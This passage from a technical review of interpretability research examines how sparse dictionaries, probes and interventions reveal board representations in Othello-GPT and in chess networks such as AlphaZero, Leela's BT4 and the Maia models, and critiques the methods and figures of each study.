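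The F1 scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary play, because Zhang's data for the trees has equal numbers of positions where a latent fires and where it does not. Suppose a latent fires in 1% of positions, and a rule correctly predicts 99% of those firings but also wrongly predicts a firing in 1% of the other positions. On balanced data its F1 is 0.99. In 10,000 ordinary positions it would make 99 correct predictions of firing and 99 false ones, and its F1 would be 0.66. Testing the finished trees on unselected games would show how many of the near-perfect rules keep their high F1 scores.

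A second analysis compared single trees with random forests, which combine 100 trees. Zhang found that about 70% of latents had an F1 above 0.9 with both methods, while 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of autoencoder latents did with neither. Zhang therefore attributes most of the unexplained latents to the list of questions rather than to the trees. But in the counts behind the table, only 50% of autoencoder latents have an F1 above 0.90 with a single tree. The share that passes with both methods cannot exceed the share that passes with a single tree, so the two analyses must differ in some way that the thesis does not explain.

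### Six interventions in one game

A tree shows that a latent's activation correlates with a board fact, but not that the model uses the latent. Zhang therefore changed latents directly and measured the model's predicted moves. Squares are numbered from 0 to 35.

| Dictionary and layer | Change | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, 1 | Swap "last move was 32" and "last move was 18" | Move legal only after 18: 0.05% to 14.1% |
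| Transcoder, 5 | Switch off 9 latents for the opponent's disc on 8 | Move legal only on the altered board: 0.02% to 7.4% |
| Transcoder, 1 | Switch off "19 not yet played" at one move | Playing 19: 40.5% to 21.4% |
| Transcoder, 2 | Switch off a latent with a complex rule | All legal moves: 75.1% to 91.4% |
| Autoencoder, 3 | Switch off "16 not yet played" | Playing 16: down by more than 90% at all 14 moves where it was legal |
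| Autoencoder, 5 | Switch off 10 latents for the opponent's disc on 20 | Moves legal only on the altered board: 20.0% to 34.1% |

The swap is the most convincing result. It also cut the probability of moves that were legal only after 32 from 12.7% to 0.2%, so the model behaved as if it had seen a different move. In the two experiments on the opponent's discs, switching off an unrelated latent instead had almost no effect.

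The board edits were only partly successful. After the edit to square 8, the model still gave 21.8% probability to moves that were legal only on the real board, about three times as much as it gave to the move legal only on the altered board. Similar edits in layers 3 and 4 did almost nothing, perhaps because other latents hold the same information. Nanda and colleagues' edits along probe directions brought the average number of errors per position close to zero, though in a different model. The complex latent in layer 2 made the prediction worse at the chosen move, where the model gave 19.6% probability to a square that already held a disc.

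All six experiments come from a single 32-move game, and Zhang presents them as case studies. They show that some individual latents influence the model's predictions when the dictionary is in place. None tests a link between two latents, for example by removing a "last move" latent in layer 1 and checking whether the expected board latent in layer 5 switches off. Zhang did not try to trace circuits across layers, arguing that this requires interpretable latents at every depth and that fewer than 2% of the last layer's transcoder latents have near-perfect rules. But a circuit for a board fact does not have to reach the last layer, so tracing could start at the layer 5 latent for an opponent's disc and work back to the moves that put it there.

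## Chess networks that are given the board as input

Othello-GPT and ChessGPT receive only moves, so a latent for "knight on f3" shows that the network has computed the knight's location from the moves. Many other chess networks receive the position itself. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these, Maia-3, which predicts human moves. Its input describes each square with twelve numbers, one for each piece type and color. The number for the piece on that square is 1, and the others are 0. A latent for "knight here" may only copy one of these numbers, so a dictionary could reconstruct the whole board without showing that the network had learned anything about chess.

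Relations between pieces are more informative than piece positions, which the input already gives. A bishop on d3 attacks h7 only if e4, f5 and g6 are empty, and no single input number encodes this. The network also has to compute threats and the move it is about to choose. The input is a useful baseline. If a simple classifier predicts a fact more accurately from an inner layer than from the input, the network has probably computed part of it.

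### Matrix factorization of AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes could predict many human chess concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from its board input. They also tried a method that needs no labels.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, which the paper counts as layers. After each one, every square of the board has 256 activations, none of them negative. McGrath and colleagues collected these activations for 10,000 positions in a table *Z* with 640,000 rows, one for each square of each position. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates such a table as the product of two smaller ones:

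$$Z\approx\Omega F,\qquad \Omega\ge 0,\quad F\ge 0$$

Each row of *F* is a factor, a pattern over the 256 activations. Each row of Ω lists how much of each factor one square contains. The procedure chooses *F* and Ω to minimize the squared error. It produced 720 factors, 36 per layer.

A factor plays the same role as a latent. Because 36 is far fewer than 256, however, this method compresses the activations, while the dictionaries discussed so far spread them over a larger set. The method has no explicit sparsity penalty. Instead, it encourages separate parts by banning negative numbers, so that factors can add to each other but not cancel.

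Since each square has its own weights, a researcher can draw a factor as a map of the board. One set of factors shows how the network computes diagonal moves. In the first layer, they cover moves of at most three squares, and only towards the upper right. Longer moves need more layers because convolutions pass information only between neighbouring squares. A factor in layer 3 appears to count the opposing pieces that can move to each square, which would help evaluate exchanges. Another seems to highlight good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

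McGrath and colleagues based these readings on maps for 50 random positions. They could not explain most factors in the later layers, and said that no interpretation is definitive until someone tests it quantitatively, ideally by changing the input. Interpreting the maps also requires assuming that activations stored at a square describe that part of the board. The network's structure encourages this but does not enforce it.

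A second analysis shows that the input can persist through a network, so a latent from a deep layer can still be a copy of it. McGrath and colleagues measured how individual activations varied with the pieces on the board over 1.4 million positions. One activation at e4 corresponds to a pair of opposing central pawns in both layer 1 and layer 20. Another changes across the layers, corresponding first to an opposing bishop in the centre, then to an opposing pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

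### Splitting up Leela Chess Zero

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies sparse dictionaries to BT4, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. BT4 has 15 layers and treats the 64 squares as tokens, each with a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. The engine normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations, but the researchers studied the network alone, which chose each move in a single pass. Without search, BT4 found the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

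They trained a transcoder for every MLP and a second kind of dictionary, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), for every attention layer. Both kinds have 16,384 latents per layer and keep the 30 largest activations on each square. Only attention can move information from one square to another. Each Lorsa latent is a small attention head that reads one number from every square. Its activation on square *i* is

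$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)$$

where **x**ⱼ is the activation vector of square *j*, **w** determines what the latent reads there, and *A* is the attention that square *i* pays to square *j*. Each term is the contribution of one square. If a latent is active on h7, for example, the terms can show that the signal came from a bishop on d3. He and colleagues had to treat attention weights as constants in their Othello circuits, whereas a Lorsa latent computes its own.

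The dictionaries are only moderately accurate. They explain more than 60% of the variance in every module's output, with the lowest values in the attention layers in the middle of the network. To limit the damage from this error, the researchers did not run the network on the reconstructions. They let it run on its own activations and changed one latent's contribution:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,a\,\mathbf{d}$$

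Here **h** is the residual stream, *a* is the latent's activation and **d** is its decoder direction. Setting α to −1 removes the latent's contribution but keeps everything the dictionary failed to capture. Zhang instead inserted the dictionary into the network for the Othello interventions.

### Kinds of latent

The researchers wrote rules for 21 latents and checked where each latent fired, counting it as active on a square when its activation there exceeded 10% of its maximum. The table gives examples from each category, with layers numbered from 1.

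| Category | Squares where the latent should fire | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece detection | Opponent's knights | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Movement | Squares the player's bishop can reach | 9 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Spatial relation | Squares of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 8 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Capture | Opposing pieces that the player's pawn can take | 7 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
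| Tactic | Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 2 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Tactic | Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 14 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Position value | All squares, when the predicted value exceeds 0.8 | 15 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Source square | Start of the predicted move | 15 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Target square | End of the predicted move | 15 | 99.2% | 78.7% |

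The perfect score for knights is the least surprising, since the input marks every knight. The movement and capture latents are better evidence of computation, because their rules depend on several squares. For source and target squares, the "ground truth" is the network's own output rather than a fact about the board, so these latents show where the network stores its choice of move.

Tactical latents are the hardest to confirm. Five of the six have a precision between 64.5% and 83.5%, below the 95% that Karvonen and colleagues required to label a latent. The researchers attribute some of the errors to weak activations on irrelevant squares, and the low recall to latents that are more specific than the rules. The test also doesn't fully support some of the labels. For example, the researchers interpret the layer 14 latent in the table as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can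 give checkmate, but the rule requires only a check.

The recall figures may be too high. The researchers calculated both measures from up to 1,000 activations of each latent. If the latent fired somewhere in every sampled position, the calculation left out any position where it should have fired but did not fire at all.

The 21 latents were also hand-picked from about 490,000. In a broader check, three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently latents and neurons responded to one thing. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa latents 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. The latents are therefore much easier to interpret than neurons, though these ratings do not measure whether the interpretations are correct.

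### Tracing a checkmate

In the study's main example, White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). The bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. The network gives Qxh7 a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

To trace a move, the researchers

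1. removed each active latent in turn and measured the change in the move's probability,
2. kept the 200 latents with the largest influence,
3. removed each of these and measured how the later ones changed, and
4. drew a link wherever a later latent's activation changed by more than a tenth.

The resulting graph suggested more specific interventions:

| Intervention | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
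| None | 28.8% |
| Block attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop latents | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those latents | 0.7% |
| Copy a "rook defends this square" latent from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" latent on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of a "queen exchange" latent on h3 | 32.4% |

The three bishop latents, in layers 2, 8 and 9, represent the bishop's control of h7 from d3. Their decoder directions are similar, with cosines between 0.82 and 0.97, so the network seems to write nearly the same information three times. Removing the latents' contributions lowers the probability of the mating move by only about five percentage points. Subtracting the contributions twice lowers it to 0.7%, but this result is harder to interpret because the second subtraction adds an equal signal in the opposite direction,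 which the network may never produce in play.

Copying the rook latent to h7 had a larger effect, and it also switched off later latents that mark h7 as a target for the queen. This direction evidently makes the network less likely to capture. It is less clear what the latent normally represents. Because the latent is inactive on h7, the researchers inferred that the network represents the pawn as undefended, but the rule they used to check the latent involves an opposing knight. If the latent is active only for knights that a rook defends, it would be inactive on a pawn whether or not the rook defended it.

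Because this network is given the board, the researchers could delete the g2 pawn from the input and compare the result with removing the pawn's latent. This test is not possible in Othello-GPT, where deleting a disc would mean changing the list of moves. Deleting the pawn and removing its latent had almost the same effect on all three candidate moves. The latent may only repeat the input, but it gives a reliable way to edit what later layers receive.

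The researchers argue that this pawn matters to the mate on h7 because it protects the queen on h3, which leads the network to overvalue its defences and overlook the immediate win. Removing the pawn latent reduced the activation of the queen-exchange latent on h3 by 37%, and the strength of the queen-exchange latent correlates at 0.52 with whether the queen is protected. But subtracting twice the queen-exchange latent's contribution raised the probability of mate by less than four percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn latent. The researchers also proposed a second route, through a latent for threats from an opposing rook or queen. Copying that latent's activation from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%, whereas removing the pawn latent lowered it to 1.2%. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore pass through latents that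 the explanation leaves out, or through combinations of latents that these tests did not cover.

### Competing moves and later moves

To test whether the network processes different moves separately, the researchers compared the 100 most influential latents for each of its top two moves in many positions. The two lists overlapped by an average of 7.05% of all latents on either list, which corresponds to about 13 shared latents. Random selections would overlap by 0.17%. When both moves began from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%.

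The lowest overlap, 1.63%, came from positions where the network preferred one move by at least 80 percentage points. The researchers interpret this as greater separation in confident decisions. But the second move had a probability of at most 10% in these positions. When drawing individual pathways, the researchers concentrated on moves above 25% because less likely moves are more susceptible to noise. The same noise could make these lists look more separate than they are.

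Latents on a move's source and target squares account for a growing share of the influence on that move in deeper layers, reaching nearly 100% by the last layer. The last-layer figure is almost inevitable because the network's final step calculates each move's score from the activations on those two squares, so the gradual rise through the earlier layers is more informative.

Some latents seem to represent moves beyond the next one. In one position, the network sacrifices a knight on g6 to prepare checkmate by a rook on h4. The pathway for the sacrifice includes latents on h4 that represent the rook's coming attack, and a Lorsa latent in the last layer that carries this information to g6. Earlier work with activation patching had found signs of look-ahead in a Leela network. The input contains the positions of the pieces but not future moves, so a latent that represents a future move cannot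 be a copy of the input.

### Steering Maia-2 at different skill levels

Engines such as Leela are built to find the best move, whereas the Maia networks predict the move a person would play, including mistakes. Maia-2 receives the position and the players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) asks whether Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings because it represents less about the position or because it uses the same information differently. The researchers collected about 1.15 million positions where the network blunders when given the lowest rating but finds the best move when given higher ones.

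The first probes covered 172 concepts, most of them about whether one side attacks a piece on a given square more times than the other side defends it. Their accuracy averaged 96% and hardly changed with player rating. Probes trained on activations at the highest rating still scored about 93% on activations at the lowest.

Some of this stability follows from the network's design. Maia-2 processes the board with convolutions and then two transformer blocks, and the rating affects only the attention in those blocks. The convolutions therefore produce the same board features at every rating, and the residual stream can carry them to the probes. All 172 concepts also describe the current board, which the network receives as input. Probing the features before the first transformer block would show how much of the 96% was already present.

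Jiao and colleagues then trained a JumpReLU autoencoder on the MLP output of each block. Maia-2's eight tokens stand for different features of the whole board, not for squares, so they averaged the output over the tokens. To choose between versions of each dictionary, they found the latent with the highest AUROC for each of 93 labelled concepts and kept the version with the best overall result. The chosen dictionaries have 16,384 latents each.

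Of the 93 concepts, 29 are board properties, such as checks, open files and possible captures on key squares. The other 64 are piece locations, which the input already contains. If each concept counts equally, more than two-thirds of the selection score depends on concepts that latents might match only by repeating the input. The choice of dictionary also relied on concept labels, so it was not fully unsupervised, although the training was.

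For steering, they ranked the second block's latents separately for each of the 172 concepts, again by AUROC. They multiplied the activations of the top 1 to 20 latents by a factor between 2 and 20, decoded the result, and replaced the MLP's output with it. They chose the number of latents and the factor on training positions, separately for each concept and rating category, except that the highest category reused the settings of the neighbouring one. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random latents. The table shows how often the network found the best move, averaged over the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

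| Rating | No change | Random latents | Concept latents | Retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Steering helped most at the ratings where the network had originally missed the best move. At those ratings, the share of predictions that were blunders fell from 52.5% to 32.1%, while steering random latents reduced it only to 47.3%. The accuracy of the existing probes changed by less than one percentage point, so steering did not work by making the concepts much easier to read. Because steering multiplies latents, it leaves inactive ones at zero, so the improvement must come from latents that were already active at the low rating. This supports the view that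 the network had the information but gave it too little weight.

The choice of test positions weakens this evidence. For a concept such as "the opponent has an underdefended piece on e5", a position qualifies only if the best move deals with that piece and the move predicted at a low rating does not. Amplifying the latents for this concept therefore directs the network towards the square that matters, which is information it would not have in an ordinary game. A fairer test would include positions where the same piece is underdefended but the best move lies elsewhere.

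The last column of the table has the same problem. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, separately for each concept. The retrained versions did very well on their own concepts, but on others they did worse on average than the original network in all but the lowest rating band. Jiao and colleagues see this as a sign that each version uses knowledge specific to its concept, but it would also happen if each version had learned to favour the moves that usually solve its own set of positions.

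### Locating latents on the board in Maia-3

Maia-3 is more convenient for this work than Maia-2 because, like Leela's BT4, it has one token for each square. A latent in a Maia-2 dictionary has a single activation for the whole position, so a researcher has to work out from many examples which pieces it responds to. A latent in Maia-3 has 64 activations, one per square, which can show where the pattern is. For example, a latent for an opposing knight pinned by a bishop would be active on the knight's square. One latent can also cover the same relation anywhere on the board, whereas a dictionary for whole positions might need a different latent for each square.

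The square where a latent fires is where the network stores the information, which may not be where the relevant piece stands. In BT4, the bishop latents fired on h7 although the bishop stood on d3, and the value latents fired on every square.

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents from the fourth layer help to predict the fifth layer's MLP output as well as the fourth's:

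$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_4=W_{4\to4}\,\mathbf{f}_4+\mathbf{b}_{4\to4}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_5=W_{4\to5}\,\mathbf{f}_4+W_{5\to5}\,\mathbf{f}_5+\mathbf{b}_{4\to5}+\mathbf{b}_{5\to5}$$

Here **f** is a layer's list of latent activations, each *W* is a decoder and each **b** is a learned constant. This arrangement lets one latent represent information that both MLPs write, like the repeated message about the bishop in BT4. Because it covers only two layers, it cannot trace a computation through the network.

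The paper reports a reconstruction error of 1.6% and a sparsity of 0.90. If the second figure means that 90% of each layer's 8,192 latents are inactive, about 800 are active on every square, far more than the 30 in each BT4 dictionary. The small error would then not show that the latents are good units of explanation.

To find out what the latents represent, Monroe and colleagues examined the squares that activated them most strongly. They annotated the first 20 latents in each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. Of the 38 descriptions in the captions, six say "not interpretable" and a seventh says "not fully interpretable". Many of the others describe relations that the input does not state directly:

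- a square from which the player's knight can give check
- a square to which a pawn can advance to attack an opposing bishop
- an opposing knight that the player's bishop pins
- a square where a piece could block an opposing pawn's advance

Some descriptions name two patterns instead of one. One latent responds to a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn, and another responds to queenside castling or tension between two particular pawns. These latents may have two unrelated meanings, or each may represent a single pattern that the annotators did not recognize.

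The Maia-3 latents were sampled at random, which is an advantage over the 21 latents that the BT4 researchers selected, but the evidence for each description is weaker. Each description is based only on the latent's strongest activations, with no interventions or measurements of precision and recall, and Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary. The strongest activations can be misleading, as with ChessGPT's latent 172. Most of the Maia-3 descriptions are specific enough to write as python-chess rules, so a program could test them over the full range of activations.

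## Why dictionaries and probes divide the board differently

Linear probes read Othello-GPT's board one square at a time, while many dictionary latents stand for groups of discs. Joseph Bloom, commenting on Huben's report, said that a number of people had expected the two to match. The case for expecting a match goes roughly like this:

1. A linear probe can read the state of every square from the network's activations.
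2. Adding a probe's direction to the activations changes the predicted moves as the edited board requires.
3. The network therefore uses the state of each square as a variable in its own computation.
4. A dictionary that recovers the network's variables should therefore have one latent for each state of each square.

There is good evidence that the state of a square can be read from the network and edited. That evidence gives much weaker support for conclusions about which variables the network uses. Even if those variables are single squares, a good dictionary doesn't need a latent for each one.

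### What edits along probe directions establish

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, ran the edit on 1,000 held-out Othello positions. They flipped or removed a disc to define a target board, and kept only targets with a different set of legal moves. They then added the matching probe direction at the last move in every layer. The model's predictions had close to zero errors on average, even when several squares were edited at once. On each position, they tried all combinations of ten edit strengths, or 1,000 combinations for three squares. If they kept the best one, the result applies to edits tuned for each position, and a fixed strength might do worse.

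In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained his own model with the same architecture and edited its internal representation to flip the disc on A1, in a position where this should not have affected the legal moves. The edit also flipped B2 in the probe's reading, and the model gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal. Adding a multiple α of A1's direction changes B2's score by α times the dot product of the two directions, so the edit leaves B2's score unchanged only if the directions are perpendicular. Baldwin could not tell whether the network's representations of the two squares overlap or the probe had learned to treat B2 as weak evidence about A1.

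He also replaced the whole residual stream. He used the probe's pseudo-inverse to calculate an activation vector for a chosen board, then overwrote the model's own vector with it. The model's predictions often fitted the new board closely. In about 28,000 trials, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate after layer 6. (Layers in this section count from 1.) These results are strong evidence that the later layers can work from the board state alone.

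Neither kind of edit shows that single squares are the network's units. Suppose a later neuron responds to the sum of two facts, A and B. Editing along A's direction, B's direction, or their sum changes the neuron's output. All three edits have predictable effects on the moves, so their success doesn't show which direction the network uses as a unit. Replacing the whole board has the same limitation, because a vector that specifies every square also specifies every group of squares.

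Another of Baldwin's experiments shows that an accurate probe need not correspond to a separate variable in the model. He trained a model on games whose moves favoured one corner of the board, and a probe could identify the corner with 99% accuracy. But a probe on a model trained on ordinary games reached 93% on the same task, presumably because the discs reveal the preference. Adding the corner direction to the activations also changed the model's representation of the board, and Baldwin could not completely reverse its preference for the corner.

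### Neurons that respond to patterns

The network's neurons provide more direct evidence about its units. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, looks for neurons that detect the flanking patterns that make a move legal. It identifies 610 MLP neurons that each match a set of patterns for the same move, with an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 positions.

These neurons in layers 5 to 7 cover 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns that Lin and colleagues count. With a cut-off of 0.9 and no restriction to a single move, coverage is 90.6%. The true figures are probably higher, because a count over all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036, and 76 of those patterns cannot occur. They would make a move on a centre square legal, and the centre squares are never empty. If no neuron matched any of the 76, coverage of the patterns that can occur is 81% at the stricter cut-off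 and 98% at the looser one.

Switching off one of these neurons in layers 4 to 7 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other squares. Switching off a neuron in the last layer instead raised the probability by an average of 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons help even out the predictions over all legal moves, much like the inhibitory latents in the 6×6 model described earlier.

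*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this work by fitting each neuron with a decision tree at most four questions deep. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 6, the tree explains more than 70% of the variance. Two comparisons help to identify what these neurons compute:

- The trees predict activations better than weighted sums of a few board facts do, so many neurons depend on combinations of facts that a sum cannot express.
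- Trees that receive the linear probes' readings do about as well as trees that receive the true board.

Together, these results suggest that the neurons take in information about single squares and put out information about patterns.

To test the patterns, Singh and colleagues chose two for each playable square, such as a diagonal and a row that both make the move legal. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and used the other as a control. Outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases where the targeted pattern made the move legal, and in 7.9% of cases where the control pattern did. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to make the same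 prediction.

Neurons also update several squares together. Neuron 421 in layer 2 responds when A4 was the last move and both B4 and C4 hold discs, and it pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a mistake when B4 or C4 holds one of the mover's own discs, and the model then doesn't compute the correct state until later layers. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the model computes the board by adding up many local rules like this one, each of which can be wrong. If so, many neurons contribute to a running total that represents a square's state, and later neurons can use that total even though no single neuron computes it.

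They do not rule out a more compact algorithm. One commenter on their report noted that even a standard circuit for fast parallel addition looks like a collection of unrelated local checks when examined gate by gate. A short description of how the rules vary from square to square would count as an algorithm, even if the network stores every rule separately.

On this account, the features a dictionary should contain depend on the layer. After layer 6, the residual stream holds both the square states from earlier layers and the output of the pattern neurons, so a latent for a whole pattern there may accurately describe something the network has computed. This fits Huben's finding that single-square latents were most common in earlier layers.

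It may also explain why raw neurons did so well when Karvonen scored them on Othello boards in the same way as dictionary latents. A neuron that fires only when C1 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E1 is the mover's own detects both discs with perfect precision, although it misses most positions where either disc is present. The labelling step of board reconstruction uses only precision, so the neuron would receive both labels. A neuron that covers several patterns would receive fewer labels, since no one disc has to appear in all of them. Even so, a good reconstruction score does not require units that each represent a single square.

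### Structure that squares share

Even the probe directions may not be the simplest description of the board. A standard set of probes treats "my disc on d3" and "my disc on d4" as unrelated, with separate weights for each. Lee and colleagues built a probe that must compose every square state from shared parts:

$$\text{score}(s,c)=\mathbf{r}_s^{\top}B\,\mathbf{f}_c,\qquad B=M(\mathbf{x})$$

Each square *s* has a vector **r** of 52 numbers, and each state *c* (empty, mine or theirs) has a vector **f** of two numbers. The linear map *M* turns the 512 activations into a 52×2 table *B*, which represents the current board. Multiplying the table by a square's vector on one side and a state's vector on the other gives the score for that square being in that state. This is a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for a neural network to store which item fills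 which role.

The tensor product probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds on activations after layer 6 from the same games and found almost equal accuracy, 99.20% for the tensor product probe and 99.37% for the linear ones. However, the linear probes don't need all of their parameters. Their predictions depend only on the differences between a square's three scores, so two weight vectors per square are enough, or 65,536 parameters in total. The tensor product probe has only 14% fewer than that.

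Lee and colleagues also compressed the ordinary linear probes by keeping only the largest components of their weights. With 80 components, which take about as many parameters as the tensor product probe, accuracy fell to 85%. They conclude that the tensor product probe has found structure beyond a simple reduction in dimensions. The comparison somewhat favors that probe, because it can use 104 independent directions (52 × 2) and because they trained it for accuracy but chose the 80 components by size.

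The square vectors give better evidence of shared structure. About 60% of a square's nearest vectors belong to adjacent squares on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. As a control, Lee and colleagues gave each square state a random vector, added up the 64 vectors for each real Othello board, and trained the same kind of probe on the sums. In this control, the same distance explained only 24% of the variance.

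The vectors are not unique, since one can rotate or stretch them and adjust *M* to compensate. Cao and colleagues found that the angle between two of the state vectors shifted from 131° to 105° between training runs with the same accuracy. Square vectors can be changed in the same way, so a single similarity figure means little on its own. But this was also true of the probe for the random vectors, so its lower figure suggests that OthelloGPT itself gives neighbouring squares related directions. Baldwin's edit, which affected both A1 and B2, would fit this, as would neurons that update several neighbouring squares together.

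Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes tensor products or stores squares and colours separately. They also had to know in advance that the board consists of squares and colours. They ask whether some dictionary latents correspond to interactions between components, which a list of independent directions cannot show.

### Why sparsity favours conjunctions

Even if the network uses one variable per fact, a dictionary trained for sparsity can still learn conjunction latents, which fire only when several facts hold together, rather than one latent per fact.

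Suppose a network represents facts A and B with perpendicular unit vectors **a** and **b**, and adds each vector to its activations when the corresponding fact holds. One dictionary has a latent for each fact. Another has three latents, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The direction for "both" is the unit vector (**a** + **b**)/√2, so its latent needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct **a** + **b**.

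| Facts that hold | Probability | Two latents: number active | Two latents: total activation | Three latents: number active | Three latents: total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.77 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly. The conjunction latent lowers L0 from 1.0 to 0.6 and the average L1 penalty from 1.0 to 0.77, so training prefers the dictionary with three latents. A standard autoencoder can implement it exactly. If *x*_A and *x*_B are the activations along the two directions, the encoder computes

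$$f_{A\text{ only}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_A-x_B),\qquad f_{B\text{ only}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_B-x_A)$$

$$f_{\text{both}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_A+x_B-1)\big)$$

The best single detector of A is now the latent for "both". It has no false positives, but it is active with probability 0.4, while A holds with probability 0.5. Its recall is therefore 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. By the formula given earlier for such latents, its AUROC is exactly 0.9, so it just misses Huben's requirement of more than 0.9. Yet the dictionary has lost no information about A, because A holds exactly when either "A without B" or "both" is active. Board reconstruction would label these two latents A and score 1.0, while coverage would be 0.89. The two scores can therefore differ even when the dictionary is perfectly accurate and the network's own units are single facts.

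The L1 saving grows with the size of the group. If *k* facts hold together, separate latents have a total activation of *k*, while a single latent for the group has an activation of only √*k*. For a line of five discs, that is 5 against 2.24. A conjunction helps even when the facts are uncorrelated, because the average saving for a pair is (2 − √2) times the probability that both hold, which is positive for any pair that ever co-occurs. The number of latents limits how many groups can have their own. An Othello board has 8,064 possible pairs of discs, about as many as the latents in the larger dictionaries, and far more groups of three or more. Training should therefore favour common groups, such as long lines of one colour.

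Penalties that more closely approximate the number of active latents favor conjunctions even more strongly. Replacing two latents of activation 1 with one of √2 reduces the L1 penalty by 29%, and the penalty at *p* = 0.2, where p-annealing ends, by 46%. The newer training methods can therefore correct shrinkage while moving a dictionary further from one latent per square.

The example does not explain all of Huben's results. His first autoencoder used the same weights for encoding and decoding, so it could not have learned this exact solution, in which the latent for "A without B" detects **a** − **b** and writes **a**. It found fewer single squares than the later version with separate weights.

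Conjunction latents are also weak evidence about the network, because they would appear whether it computes patterns, as its neurons suggest, or stores single squares that the sparsity penalty joins together. Lee and colleagues' random-vector activations would help separate these explanations, since they are built only from single-square states, combined as on real Othello boards. If a dictionary trained on them had as many latents for lines and patterns as one trained on OthelloGPT, the network's own computation would not be needed to explain those latents. Assigning the discs' colours at random would then show how much of this result depends on the lines common in real games.

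### The dispute over the missing squares

Bloom's central objection to Huben was that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the basic things used to describe a network. Apart from latents for legal moves, he saw no clear reason why a dictionary should classify the board as the probes do. He also expected sparsity to replace a latent for A with one for "A and B" and another for "A without B", even if the model represents A itself. He therefore predicted that small combinations of latents would classify squares well. The board reconstruction scores of Karvonen and colleagues later supported this prediction, at least for combinations in which any one of several latents is enough to classify the square.

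Huben agreed that researchers cannot choose a network's units, but he worried that a network might contain two descriptions of the world, one that people understand and one that is foreign to them. A dictionary could then produce many interpretable latents and still miss the description that people need. He was concerned that researchers interpreting a far more capable AI system might see thousands of meaningful latents and have no sign that an important variable was missing.

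The later results partly address Huben's concern, because the dictionaries capture most of the board. But Karvonen and colleagues recovered it by comparing latents with the true boards from 1,000 games. A researcher without those boards would find latents such as "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" and would have to discover that dozens of them together indicate one pawn. With the true boards, a linear probe reads the squares more accurately than a dictionary does. Huben's concern therefore still applies to anyone who wants a particular variable and has no labels for it. Bloom's objection is stronger when the aim is to learn how the network works, since its neurons respond to patterns that a list of squares leaves out.

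### One latent per connection in mazes

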